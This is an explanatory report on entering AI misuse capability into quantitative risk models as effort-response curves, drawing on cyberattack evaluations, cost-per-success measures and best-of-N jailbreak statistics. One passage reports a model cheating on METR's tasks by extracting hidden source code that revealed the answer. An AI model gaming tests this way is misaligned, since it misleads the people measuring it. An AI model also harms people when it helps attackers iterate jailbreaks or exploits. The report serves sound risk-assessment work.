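# Entering AI capability into risk models as an effort-response curve

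## Why a yes-or-no capability entry is too little for a risk model

A quantitative risk model estimates how often a given kind of harm will occur and how much damage it will do. Nuclear engineers, aviation regulators and banks have long used such models. Researchers have recently begun to build them for artificial intelligence (AI), often for misuse, in which a criminal group or a hostile state uses an AI system to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. These models need an entry for what the AI system can do. Many assessments enter only a yes or a no for whether the system has the dangerous capability. The alternative is a curve that gives an attacker's probability of success at each level of effort.

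### What goes into a risk model

Risk models often start from the triplet of questions that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the triplet to AI. The answer to "what can happen" is a scenario, a chain of events that leads from a source of danger to a harm. For example, a ransomware group picks a company, tricks an employee into letting it in, moves through the network, locks the data and demands money.

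Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put numbers on such chains with four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × campaigns per attacker per year × probability that a campaign succeeds × damage per success

A campaign is everything one attacker does towards one harmful goal, and an attempt is a single try within it, such as one run of an AI model. (Murray and colleagues use "attempt" for the whole campaign.) If a campaign must complete several steps in a row, its success probability is the product of the step probabilities, so four steps at 50% each give about 6%.

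AI can change all four factors. It can bring in people who used to lack the skill, let each group run more campaigns, get an attack past a step that used to stop it, and raise the ransom that a victim pays. Murray and colleagues first estimate the factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts to estimate the same factors for attackers with a model of a stated ability, and the difference is the uplift. Capability most directly affects the probability of success.

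Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a simplified formula that shows what a yes-or-no entry looks like inside a model:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The upright bar means "given that". Before anyone has tested the system, an assessor can enter 0.3 as the first factor to express doubt. But a capability either exists or doesn't, so the entry moves towards one or zero as evidence comes in, and a zero makes the whole product zero. Such an entry is a capability flag. Wisakanto and colleagues soften it somewhat by telling assessors to consider how often each step has an opportunity to occur within the period, and by treating evidence of inability as a reason to lower a likelihood, not necessarily to set it to zero. The formula still has no term for how hard the attacker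 tries.

### Where the flags come from

Company policy is a major reason for the habit of recording capabilities this way. In September 2023 AI companies began to publish frontier safety policies, which state the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve such policies as of December 2025, nine of which contain capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

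Tests of a model rarely give a plain yes or no, so someone has to choose a cutoff. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how the company assembles tasks that represent the misuse it worries about, checks whether its models can score highly on them, and ties each capability threshold to a particular score. This reduces a graded result to whether the model reached the threshold.

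In August 2026, OpenAI could not yet rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI settled the question in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluding that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage. That description does not specify how many runs an exploit takes, what the runs cost or how often they fail.

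A yes-or-no verdict on capability is reasonable for a safety policy, because the policy has to settle whether safeguards are required. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires them before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for one at the "Critical" level. The verdict becomes a problem when someone copies it into a calculation of expected harm.

Touzet and colleagues (December 2025) complain that published AI risk estimates mostly stop at measuring capabilities. They argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, whose outputs should be in units of likelihood and harm. They call for work that combines causal scenarios, traced from hazard to harm, with numerical estimates that account for the dependencies between steps. They also concede that people trust precise-looking numbers more than they should, a warning that applies to effort-response curves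 as much as to yes-or-no entries.

Murray and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the paper with Touzet, mostly avoid a yes-or-no entry, but their method still partly relies on one. They describe a model to their experts by the hardest benchmark task it can solve, and they count a task as solved only if the model succeeds more than nine times in ten. A task that the model gets right one time in five therefore counts as unsolved, although an attacker who can check the result and try again would consider it well within reach. This loses less information than a single yes-or-no entry would, because the experts give probabilities for about five levels of capability.

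### One per cent, a hundred times

Take an attack in which the AI system succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, each attempt independent of the others. An evaluator who runs it ten times will see no success at all in nine cases out of ten, and may well enter a zero. An attacker who makes 100 attempts fails at every one of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability of at least one success is

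1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

In a risk model with invented figures, fifty groups each run two campaigns a year, a successful campaign costs the victim $10 million, and none of the groups could carry out the attack without the AI system.

| Entry for the AI system | Expected successes per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Flag set to zero | 0 | $0 |
| 1% per attempt, 1 attempt per campaign | 1 | $10 million |
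| 1% per attempt, 10 attempts per campaign | 9.6 | $96 million |
| 1% per attempt, 100 attempts per campaign | 63 | $634 million |
| Flag set to one | 100 | $1 billion |

The AI system is the same in every row. A flag of one overstates the damage a hundredfold if the groups can make only one attempt, and by a little over half if they can make a hundred. A flag of zero is wrong in every row. Neither flag works because the right number depends on how many attempts the attackers' budget allows, which a yes-or-no entry can't record.

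Treating attempts as independent simplifies the model, but real attackers' attempts are not independent. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers use the first 100 failures to design the 101st message, so a model with independent attempts underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. Such a model can also overestimate that chance if all the attempts fail for one shared reason, such as a flaw that the target has already repaired, because the hundredth attempt then adds almost nothing. Fitting a curve to actual test results therefore takes more than one success rate and an exponent.

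### The effort-response curve

The effort-response curve, s(e), gives the probability that an attacker achieves a defined harmful result with total effort e. Research papers use names such as "time-cost curve", "inference scaling curve" and "attack success rate at N attempts" for closely related curves. Because e is cumulative, the curve never falls. A yes-or-no capability entry replaces this curve with a flat line at zero or one.

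The curve has three inputs. The first is the number of attempts, as in the example above. The second is elicitation effort, which is work to improve the model's performance through better tools, better prompts, a larger computing budget or further training. It raises each attempt's chance of success. If a month of tool-building raises that chance from 1% to 3%, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds rises from 63% to 95%. The third is attacker type, a class of attackers with similar skill, money, time and tolerance of failure. Murray and colleagues take their types from a scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each type needs its own curve because a hobbyist and an intelligence agency will get different results from the same hundred runs.

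Reliability engineers describe a machine by the probability that it will run for a given time without failing. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) considered what should replace time when the failure is a deliberate break-in. Time is rarely a suitable measure, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed using the attacker's effort, meant to cover money, hours, experience and ability. One of their examples is a bribe, which takes only an instant but whose chance of working depends on its size.

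Littlewood and colleagues treated the effort E up to the next breach as random and defined the security function R(e) = P(E > e), the probability that the system withstands effort e. Its complement, F(e) = 1 − R(e), is the probability that effort e has produced a breach, so it is an effort-response curve for whatever attackers the system faces. They also separated two questions that a risk model has to answer, how breaches depend on effort and how much effort attackers spend over time. They addressed only the first, partly because data on the second were hard to get and partly because it seemed more natural to treat security as a system's ability to resist a specified effort.

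If breaches arrive purely at random as effort accumulates, the curve is F(e) = 1 − exp(−λe), where λ is the breach rate per unit of effort. This is the continuous version of the formula for repeated attempts. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that attackers fit this model. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which makes later effort less productive, but they also learn from failure, which makes it more productive. These effects may cancel, but the researchers left that question to experiment. They also asked whether unlimited effort makes a breach certain. If it does not, the curve levels off below one. Their password-guessing example shows how much the curve's shape can matter. Someone who tries 100 possible passwords in random order, without repeats, has a 1% chance of success on the first guess, as in the earlier example, but is certain to succeed by the hundredth.

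Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative, and the experiments that followed were small steps. In *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues ran two experiments to investigate the problems of measuring effort and reward. Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga later added time to a formal model of attacks in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (2015), because an attacker with more time is more likely to succeed. A survey of the field, *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), describes how Leversage and Byres started from burglary ratings, which state how long a safe resists a break-in, and estimated a mean time to compromise for attackers at three skill levels. The survey also cites Verendel's conclusion about research before 2008, that "quantified security is a weak hypothesis".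 Part of the difficulty was surely that nobody could make a human attack the same system a thousand times with no memory of the earlier tries. Evaluators can do that with an AI model and log the cost of every run, although a test system is still not a real target.

### Chance and ignorance

A probability in a risk model can express two kinds of uncertainty. Stochastic (aleatory) uncertainty is variation from case to case that remains even when the model's parameters are known, as with the next throw of a die known to be fair. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about a fixed fact or parameter, which more evidence could reduce. For example, you may not know whether the milk in the fridge has gone off, but you can find out by opening the carton.

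Confusing doubt about whether a capability exists with a success rate per attempt can cause large errors. Suppose the evaluators think it 99% likely that the AI system can never carry out the attack, and 1% likely that it can do so every time. The first attempt has a 1% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is also 1%, because every attempt depends on the same unknown fact. Anyone who reads a P(capability exists) of 0.01 as a success rate per attempt will overestimate the chance of success over a hundred attempts by a factor of 63. Real curves usually mix the two, and separating them takes some care.

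Touzet and colleagues reproduce Paté-Cornell's ranking of methods. At the second-highest level, an analyst draws a single risk curve that combines chance and ignorance, so readers can't tell them apart. At the highest level, the analyst draws a family of curves, and the spread between them shows how much is unknown. Murray and colleagues chose a simpler treatment for their first models, in which all the randomness in the simulation represents ignorance about parameters and none represents variation between runs.

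### When a flag is enough

A curve takes more work to produce than a yes-or-no entry. Expert estimates for one of Murray and colleagues' risk models already take up to a month of part-time work, and for some attacks adding a curve would not improve the model.

A yes-or-no entry is enough where every relevant attacker would almost certainly succeed, including the poorest one with only a few attempts. Entering the probability of success as 1 instead of 0.95 changes the expected damage by about 5%, which is trivial compared with the usual uncertainty about the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues use similar reasoning when they decline to estimate uplift for any step of a cyberattack that succeeds more than 85% of the time without AI.

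A flag of zero is also good enough where the attack keeps failing at budgets far above what any attacker could afford. This takes evaluators more work to establish, because small chances of success add up over repeated attempts. If an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, a test of ten runs will almost always record no successes, but a group that can pay for a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The test budget therefore has to far exceed what the richest relevant attacker could spend on attempts and elicitation. Evaluators also have to repeat the test when runs become cheaper or better tools appear, since either change lets the same attacker make a larger effort on the same budget.

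## Choosing what counts as success and how effort is measured

Evaluators must define success and decide how to measure effort before they can measure an effort-response curve. The same test logs can produce very different curves depending on these two choices, and nobody can work out from the curve alone what other choices would have produced.

### The harmful result

Success is unusually easy to define for theft from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain. In a project for the Anthropic Fellows programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI agents could steal from such contracts in simulation. An attempt ended when the agent stopped working or after 60 minutes. It succeeded if the agent's script raised its balance by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency, a threshold that excludes trivial trading gains. A computer can apply this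 test without human judgement, and the test directly detects the harm itself, which is theft.

Most cybersecurity tests are further from the harm. An attempt succeeds if the agent finds a "flag", a string of characters hidden in the target system. Each test usually covers one step of an attack, such as breaking a badly built encryption scheme. Its success rate belongs at that step in the risk model and is weak evidence of how the whole campaign would go.

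Even a clear test needs a rule for successes achieved in ways the evaluators didn't intend. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

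METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, but the interval widens to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

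A risk model needs a different rule from all three. It should count a shortcut as a success if the shortcut would also work on a real target, because a criminal doesn't care whether a method breaks the rules of an exercise. It should count reading the answer out of the test software as a failure, because a real target contains no such answer. Someone has to read the transcripts to sort the cheating attempts this way.

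### Where an attempt starts and ends

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned a crash in the Firefox browser into a working exploit in 72.4% of 250 trials. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that every trial started from a known crash, that the test set-up left out Firefox's sandbox and other protections, and that nobody outside Anthropic has replicated the result. The 72.4% is therefore the probability of success when the crash is already known and those protections are absent. A modeller who uses it for attacks on ordinary Firefox users also needs the probabilities of finding a crash and of getting past the protections.

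Knowing that a target has a flaw is also a starting condition. Xiao and colleagues tested ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had already exploited. With eight attempts per contract, the models together exploited 51%. When GPT-5 made one attempt at each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, it found two it could exploit, or 0.07%. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the second test used only one model and one attempt per contract. Still, much of the gap presumably exists because most contracts have no flaw worth exploiting.

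An attempt normally means one run of the model from a fresh start, and the effort axis has to include failed runs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed. The total isn't the cost of that flaw alone, since the search also produced several dozen other findings.

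Evaluators also have to decide when to stop a run that hasn't succeeded. A low limit cuts off runs that would have succeeded, while a high one wastes money on runs that will fail anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular found in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that the cost per success on difficult challenges first falls and then rises as the limit increases.

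### Units of effort

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposed estimating the effort each stage of an attack takes, from scouting the target to acting inside it. Like Littlewood and colleagues, the researchers counted more than money and time as effort. For each stage, they considered the time, human labour and specialised knowledge needed, and the difficulty of repeating the stage against many targets. Evaluators would then measure how far an AI model reduces this effort at the stages that hold attackers back. A weighted average over a representative "basket" of attacks, modelled on the basket of goods behind an inflation index, would give a "cost differential score".

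The headline results for Gemini 2.0 Flash were still success rates. The model solved 12 of 50 challenges and succeeded in 16% of 1,270 runs, each limited to 30 commands. An averaged cost score would not be enough for a risk model in any case, because it doesn't give the chance of success at a given cost. Costing each stage separately is still useful, since one stage may need mostly computing and another mostly skilled labour.

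The number of attempts is the simplest unit of effort and can be used directly in the formula for repeated tries. But an attempt may be 30 commands long or 1,000, so counts from different tests are rarely comparable. Tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, measure the work inside an attempt and don't depend on current prices. But token counts are hard to compare between models because a large model's tokens cost more than a small one's, and they leave out human work.

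Measuring effort in dollars puts models, tools and wages on one scale that can be compared with an attacker's budget. Person-days matter when money can't quickly buy the skill. For example, if an agency has ample funds but only five people able to run the operation, labour should be a separate limit as well as a dollar amount. METR's time horizons describe how hard a task is for a human, not how much effort an attacker spends, which may be far less than 11.3 hours on an 11.3-hour task.

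### Expected cost per success

In December 2025 Irregular proposed a measure that combines the success rate with the price. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines it as

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

The article gives two results for a leading model of the time:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
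|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Dividing the cost per run by the success rate gives the same answer ($3.81 / 0.017 ≈ $224). Irregular concludes that people should treat a challenge as practically solved when a small success rate still means a manageable cost.

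The $224 is an average, and spending it doesn't guarantee a success. If attempts are independent and each has a constant 1.7% chance, $224 pays for 58 full attempts, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.983⁵⁸ ≈ 0.63

The median cost is lower than the average. Half of all attackers would succeed within 41 attempts, or about $156, but a 95% chance of success takes 175 attempts, or about $667. A risk model needs this whole range, because an attacker with $700 is much more likely to succeed than one with $150. These figures would change if some targets were harder than others.

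Irregular doesn't state how many runs its percentages are based on. One success in 24 runs would produce the second rate, 4.16%. If the rate came from that result, a 95% confidence interval for it is about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be from about $190 to $38,000.

The $965 cost per success also depends on the stopping rule. Successful runs averaged $7.15 because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 steps. If every success had come within the first $7.15 of spending, stopping all runs there would have cut the cost per success to about $172. The stopping rule also explains part of the price gap between the two challenges, since Irregular stopped runs on the first challenge after 100 steps. Irregular recommends choosing the cutoff based on what the relevant attackers could afford.

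The formula divides by zero if the model never solves a challenge. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, both on running the model and on helping it. A failure after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence that the model can't solve the challenge than a failure after $2.

Irregular has since used the measure to compare models. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 did, at a lower cost per success. It gives no dollar figures, so a modeller can't tell how large the saving was.

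### One-time costs, repeated costs and old prices

An attacker pays some costs once, such as building tools, learning to use them and getting access to the model. Others come with every attempt. In dollars,

total cost = one-time cost + attempts × (tokens × price per token + tool charges + labour)

Providers charge different rates for text that the model reads, writes or retrieves from a cache, so the token term is a sum over several counts.

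Suppose an attacker first pays a specialist $1,500 to build tools for Irregular's encryption challenge. One success then costs $1,724 on average. Over twenty similar targets, the average falls to $299 per success because the attacker can reuse the tools. A risk model that adds the $1,500 to every campaign will underestimate attackers who work at scale, and one that omits it will overestimate beginners. Irregular similarly says its own figures may be too high for attackers who invest in better tools and too low for those who can't reproduce its test set-up.

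Labour can easily cost more than computing. If a person has to spend ten minutes checking the result of each attempt, at $60 an hour, the cost per attempt rises from $3.81 to $13.81 and the expected cost per success from $224 to $812. An automatic check removes most of this added cost. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can separate real ones from false alarms.

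Dollar figures go out of date quickly. Irregular warns that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. After a tenfold price cut, the same $224 that gave the attacker a 63% chance of success would buy almost 590 attempts, and success would be nearly certain. Irregular suggests repeating the tests regularly or publishing token counts next to the dollar amounts so readers can apply current prices.

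Token counts also go out of date, because newer models can need fewer tokens for the same task. Xiao and colleagues give two figures, 66% and 70%, for the drop in tokens needed for a successful exploit over four generations of Claude models. Converting a token count at new prices is therefore valid only for the model that the evaluators tested.

### When one failure closes the way in

Expected cost per success suits attackers who can try many targets, retry freely and suffer little when they fail. Irregular says it doesn't fit other threats. When a state-backed group goes after one particular system, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, close that route for good or lead the defenders to strengthen the system. Irregular adds that most tests lack the monitoring and active defences of live systems, which affect both whether an attack succeeds and what it costs.

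A small extension of the model shows what detection does. Let each attempt succeed with probability p, and let each failure have a probability d of being noticed, which ends the campaign. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. With unlimited money the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For p = 1.7% and d = 10%, this is about 15%. The curve levels off there, however large the budget. If defenders notice every failure, the attacker has one attempt and a 1.7% chance of success.

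The expected cost per success doesn't change. With d = 10%, a campaign lasts about 8.7 attempts on average and costs about $33. Since 15% of campaigns succeed, an attacker who moves freely from one target to the next still pays $224 per success. That figure is badly misleading for an attacker who needs a particular target, so the risk model has to specify which of the two attackers it describes.

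An attacker who gets only one try needs a reliable model, and the model with the lowest cost per success may not be the most reliable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested eighteen models on 507 business tasks, with 20 trials per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, about 13 cents, but ranked third on cost per task solved in all 20 trials. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on the first measure and second on the other.

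### Attack and defence under a spending limit

Defenders use the same models, so it matters whether extra spending helps them as much as it helps attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared AI agents on two public benchmarks in July 2026, with a dollar limit on each run. The offensive benchmark, Cybench, has 39 hacking challenges with hidden flags, and the agent may submit up to three answers per run. The defensive benchmark has 31 questions about two recorded cyberattacks, which the agent investigates by searching security logs.

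To see the effect of budget, Kassianik and colleagues rescored finished runs, counting as failures any that had spent more than $0.80. This method gives several points on a curve from one set of runs. On the hacking challenges, allowing spending above $0.80 raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 55.6% to 74.4% and that of the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash from 76.1% to 86.3%. On the defensive questions, doubling DeepSeek's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the noise. They explain that extra money in an investigation often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the key piece of evidence.

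The contrast doesn't hold for every model. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 percentage points from spending above $0.80 on defence and only 2.6 on offence, where it had already solved most challenges cheaply. The defensive benchmark is also old and public. Three of the models earned about half the points from the question text alone, without any tools, possibly because they had seen the answers in training. Recalled answers cost almost nothing, so they would make the defensive curve flatter than it would be for a new incident.

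Refusals had a larger effect than budget. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 runs and solved 9.4% of the hacking challenges. It solved 87.2% in later runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, although other conditions may also have changed. Claude Fable 5 refused every run and scored zero. Counting refusals as failures is right for an attacker with an ordinary account but not for one who can get around the safeguards, so the starting conditions should include the type of access.

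Their dollar figures include model use and paid lookups but leave out computing infrastructure and analysts' time. Their cost per solved challenge can't be compared directly with Irregular's measure, because they ran each challenge three times and appear to divide the cost of all three rounds by the average number solved in one. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 is more than a single round of 39 challenges could cost at $2.10 each. For GPT-5.5 they report $1.16 per solved challenge, but dividing by successful runs, as Irregular does, gives about $0.39.

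### A specification that a reviewer can check

Evaluators can record most of these decisions before the first run and add the totals afterwards. The entries below are for an invented test of a ransomware step.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harmful result | The agent copies a marked file out of a simulated company network |
| Place in the risk model | The data-theft step only, given that the attacker is already inside |
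| Unintended routes | Count if they would work on a real network; fail if they exploit the test software |
| Starting conditions | One ordinary employee login; standard monitoring switched on; no source code |
| Model and access | Named model version, ordinary paid account, refusals count as failures |
| One attempt | One run from a fresh start, with no memory of earlier runs |
| Stopping rule | File copied, agent gives up, or $10 spent |
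| After a failure | Retry allowed unless the monitoring raises an alarm, which ends the campaign |
| One-time effort | Four person-days of tool-building |
| Effort per attempt | Tokens by type, tool charges and minutes of human checking |
| Prices | Provider's list prices on a stated date |
| Totals | 400 runs, 7 successes, $1,520 including failures: 1.75% per attempt, $217 per success before one-time costs |

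## Estimating success over repeated attempts

The invented ransomware test ended with a success rate of 1.75% per attempt. A risk model uses the probability that a group succeeds at least once in all the attempts it can make, say 100. If attempts are independent and every company network is equally hard to steal from, that probability is 83%. If some networks are much harder than others, it is lower, possibly far lower, but the 1.75% alone is not enough to calculate by how much.

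### From one task to many

As in the earlier example of a 1% chance tried a hundred times, an attacker who makes N independent attempts at a single task, each with probability p of success, succeeds at least once with probability

s(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Effort here means more runs of the same kind, since giving each run more time or computing changes p itself.

A test usually covers many tasks, such as different networks, and p varies between them. For M tasks, the average chance of success is

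s(N) = 1 − [(1 − p₁)^N + … + (1 − p_M)^N] / M

Putting the average of p over the tasks into the first formula overestimates success whenever p varies between tasks and there is more than one attempt. Suppose p is 10% on half the tasks and zero on the rest. The average is 5%, for which the first formula gives 99.4% after 100 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because the attacker almost always succeeds on the easier half and never on the other. Over 100 attempts, raising p from 5% to 10% barely increases the chance of success, while lowering it to zero eliminates that chance.

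### Three ways to average 5%

The Beta distribution is convenient for describing how p varies because it covers many shapes with two parameters, α and β. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). If α is below one, the density increases without limit as p approaches zero, so many tasks are close to impossible. For example, Beta(0.2, 3.8) has a mean of 5%, but about 55% of tasks have a p below 1%.

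Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution only raises the second exponent by N, so the integral has an exact solution:

s(N) = 1 − Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions; for whole numbers, Γ(n) = (n − 1)!. The table compares this distribution with two extreme cases that have the same mean.

| How p varies between tasks | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
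|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| Beta(0.2, 3.8) | 5% | 24% | 49% | 68% |
| 100% on one task in twenty, zero on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

An evaluator who makes one attempt at each task will measure a success rate of about 5% in every row and can't tell the rows apart. A second attempt at each task starts to distinguish them. When the first attempt succeeds, the second succeeds 5% of the time if all tasks are alike, 24% of the time under Beta(0.2, 3.8), and every time if tasks are all-or-nothing.

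Success grows slowly in the Beta row because the easy tasks drop out as the attacker solves them, leaving the hard ones. Each task's p stays the same across attempts. After j failures on a task, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + j), which is 5% at the start and 0.19% after 100 failures. To reach an average success rate of 95%, an attacker needs 59 attempts per task if all tasks have the same p, and about 11 million under Beta(0.2, 3.8).

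None of this lowers the chances of an attacker who will accept any target. If the attacker picks a new task at random for every attempt, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, whichever row of the table is correct, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.4%. The modeller therefore has to know whether a campaign stays with one target before choosing a formula.

For large N, the exact formula simplifies to

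s(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

For Beta(0.2, 3.8), the constant in brackets is about 1.28, and after 100 attempts the approximation is within half a percentage point of the exact value. The approximation is poor for small N, and at a single attempt it gives a negative probability. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects it by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. At ten attempts, the correction raises the estimate from 19% to 24%, which matches the exact formula.

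### Why average failure falls as a power law

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested models on repeated attempts at mathematics and programming problems. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) tested repeated attempts to jailbreak models, which means getting them to comply with harmful requests they normally refuse. In these very different tests, the negative logarithm of the average success rate after N attempts fell roughly as a power law, a × N^(−b). Once success is common, this logarithm nearly equals the failure rate, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by about the same factor.

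Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this power law is odd, because failure on any one task should fall exponentially. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. With p at 5%, every 45 further attempts cut that chance tenfold, which is eventually faster than any power law. They re-examined the data, which covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, and found that failure did fall exponentially on each task and that the power law appeared only in the average across tasks.

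The hard tasks explain the difference. After N attempts, the attacker has probably succeeded on tasks with p well above 1/N and probably failed on those with p well below it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/N. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), that share shrinks in proportion to N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a density produces the power law and that, under mild conditions, no other kind of density does. For a Beta distribution, the exponent b is α.

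By the same argument, the power law should not appear if every task has a p above some positive minimum. The values of p then don't cluster near zero, so average failure eventually falls exponentially. This happened with Meta's small model Llama 3 8B. Hughes and colleagues' attacks succeeded on every request within their budget, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

An evaluator can also use the argument to forecast. The usual method draws a straight line through the average results on a logarithmic chart and extends it. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the individual tasks' success counts and compute the average curve from it. Their fit includes tasks with no successes, treating p for those tasks as somewhere below the resolution of the test. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the straight line's relative error.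 On the real data, the two methods roughly agreed when they used every sample, but the true exponent there is unknown.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the concentration of hard tasks comes partly from benchmark design, since designers deliberately include a range of difficulty. They also suggest that researchers may pay more attention to benchmarks that show a neat pattern. Either would be a reason not to apply a benchmark's exponent to real targets. A bank's network and a dentist's network differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to a test designer's choices.

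### Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng and colleagues turned the Beta formula into a forecasting method, SABER, and tested it on jailbreaking. The evaluator makes n attempts at each task and counts the successes. A computer then finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The version that worked best in most of their tests uses only α from this fit, together with the success rate measured at n attempts:

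s(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − s(n)] × (n/N)^α

For example, if s(100) = 49% and α = 0.2, a tenfold increase in attempts leaves 63% of the failures, and success rises to 68%, as in the table above. Starting from a measured point makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in β and to small departures from a Beta distribution.

The test used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Feng and colleagues tested all twelve combinations of three automated attack methods, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two AI judges that decide whether an answer is harmful. For each combination they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve up to 1,000 attempts. They then used only 100 of the results per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts, and repeated this five times.

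The paper's abstract reports a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. The introduction gives 1.25 instead, but the twelve rows of the results table average 1.66 and 12.04, matching the abstract. The discussion of a chart for the same budgets gives 1.8 and 9.4. The error is roughly five to seven times smaller than the baseline's, depending on which pair is used.

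Many evaluators would use the baseline, which estimates p for each request as successes divided by attempts and puts the result into 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, its estimated p is zero, and so is its predicted chance of success however large N is. Yet a request with a true p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. In one combination, the baseline predicted 63.4%, SABER predicted 74.3% and the true rate was 75.2%.

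SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, too high in two and exact in one. The largest error was about 6 percentage points, a forecast of 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. A risk estimate based on SABER is therefore likely to be slightly too low.

The results also show why a single-attempt success rate is a bad way to rank attacks. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method's fitted distribution has a mean of about 27% and an α of 0.16, while another's has a mean of about 15% and an α of 0.37. The second method overtakes the first by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it has succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first. A larger α means faster progress on the remaining failures. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but this contradicts their own formulas.

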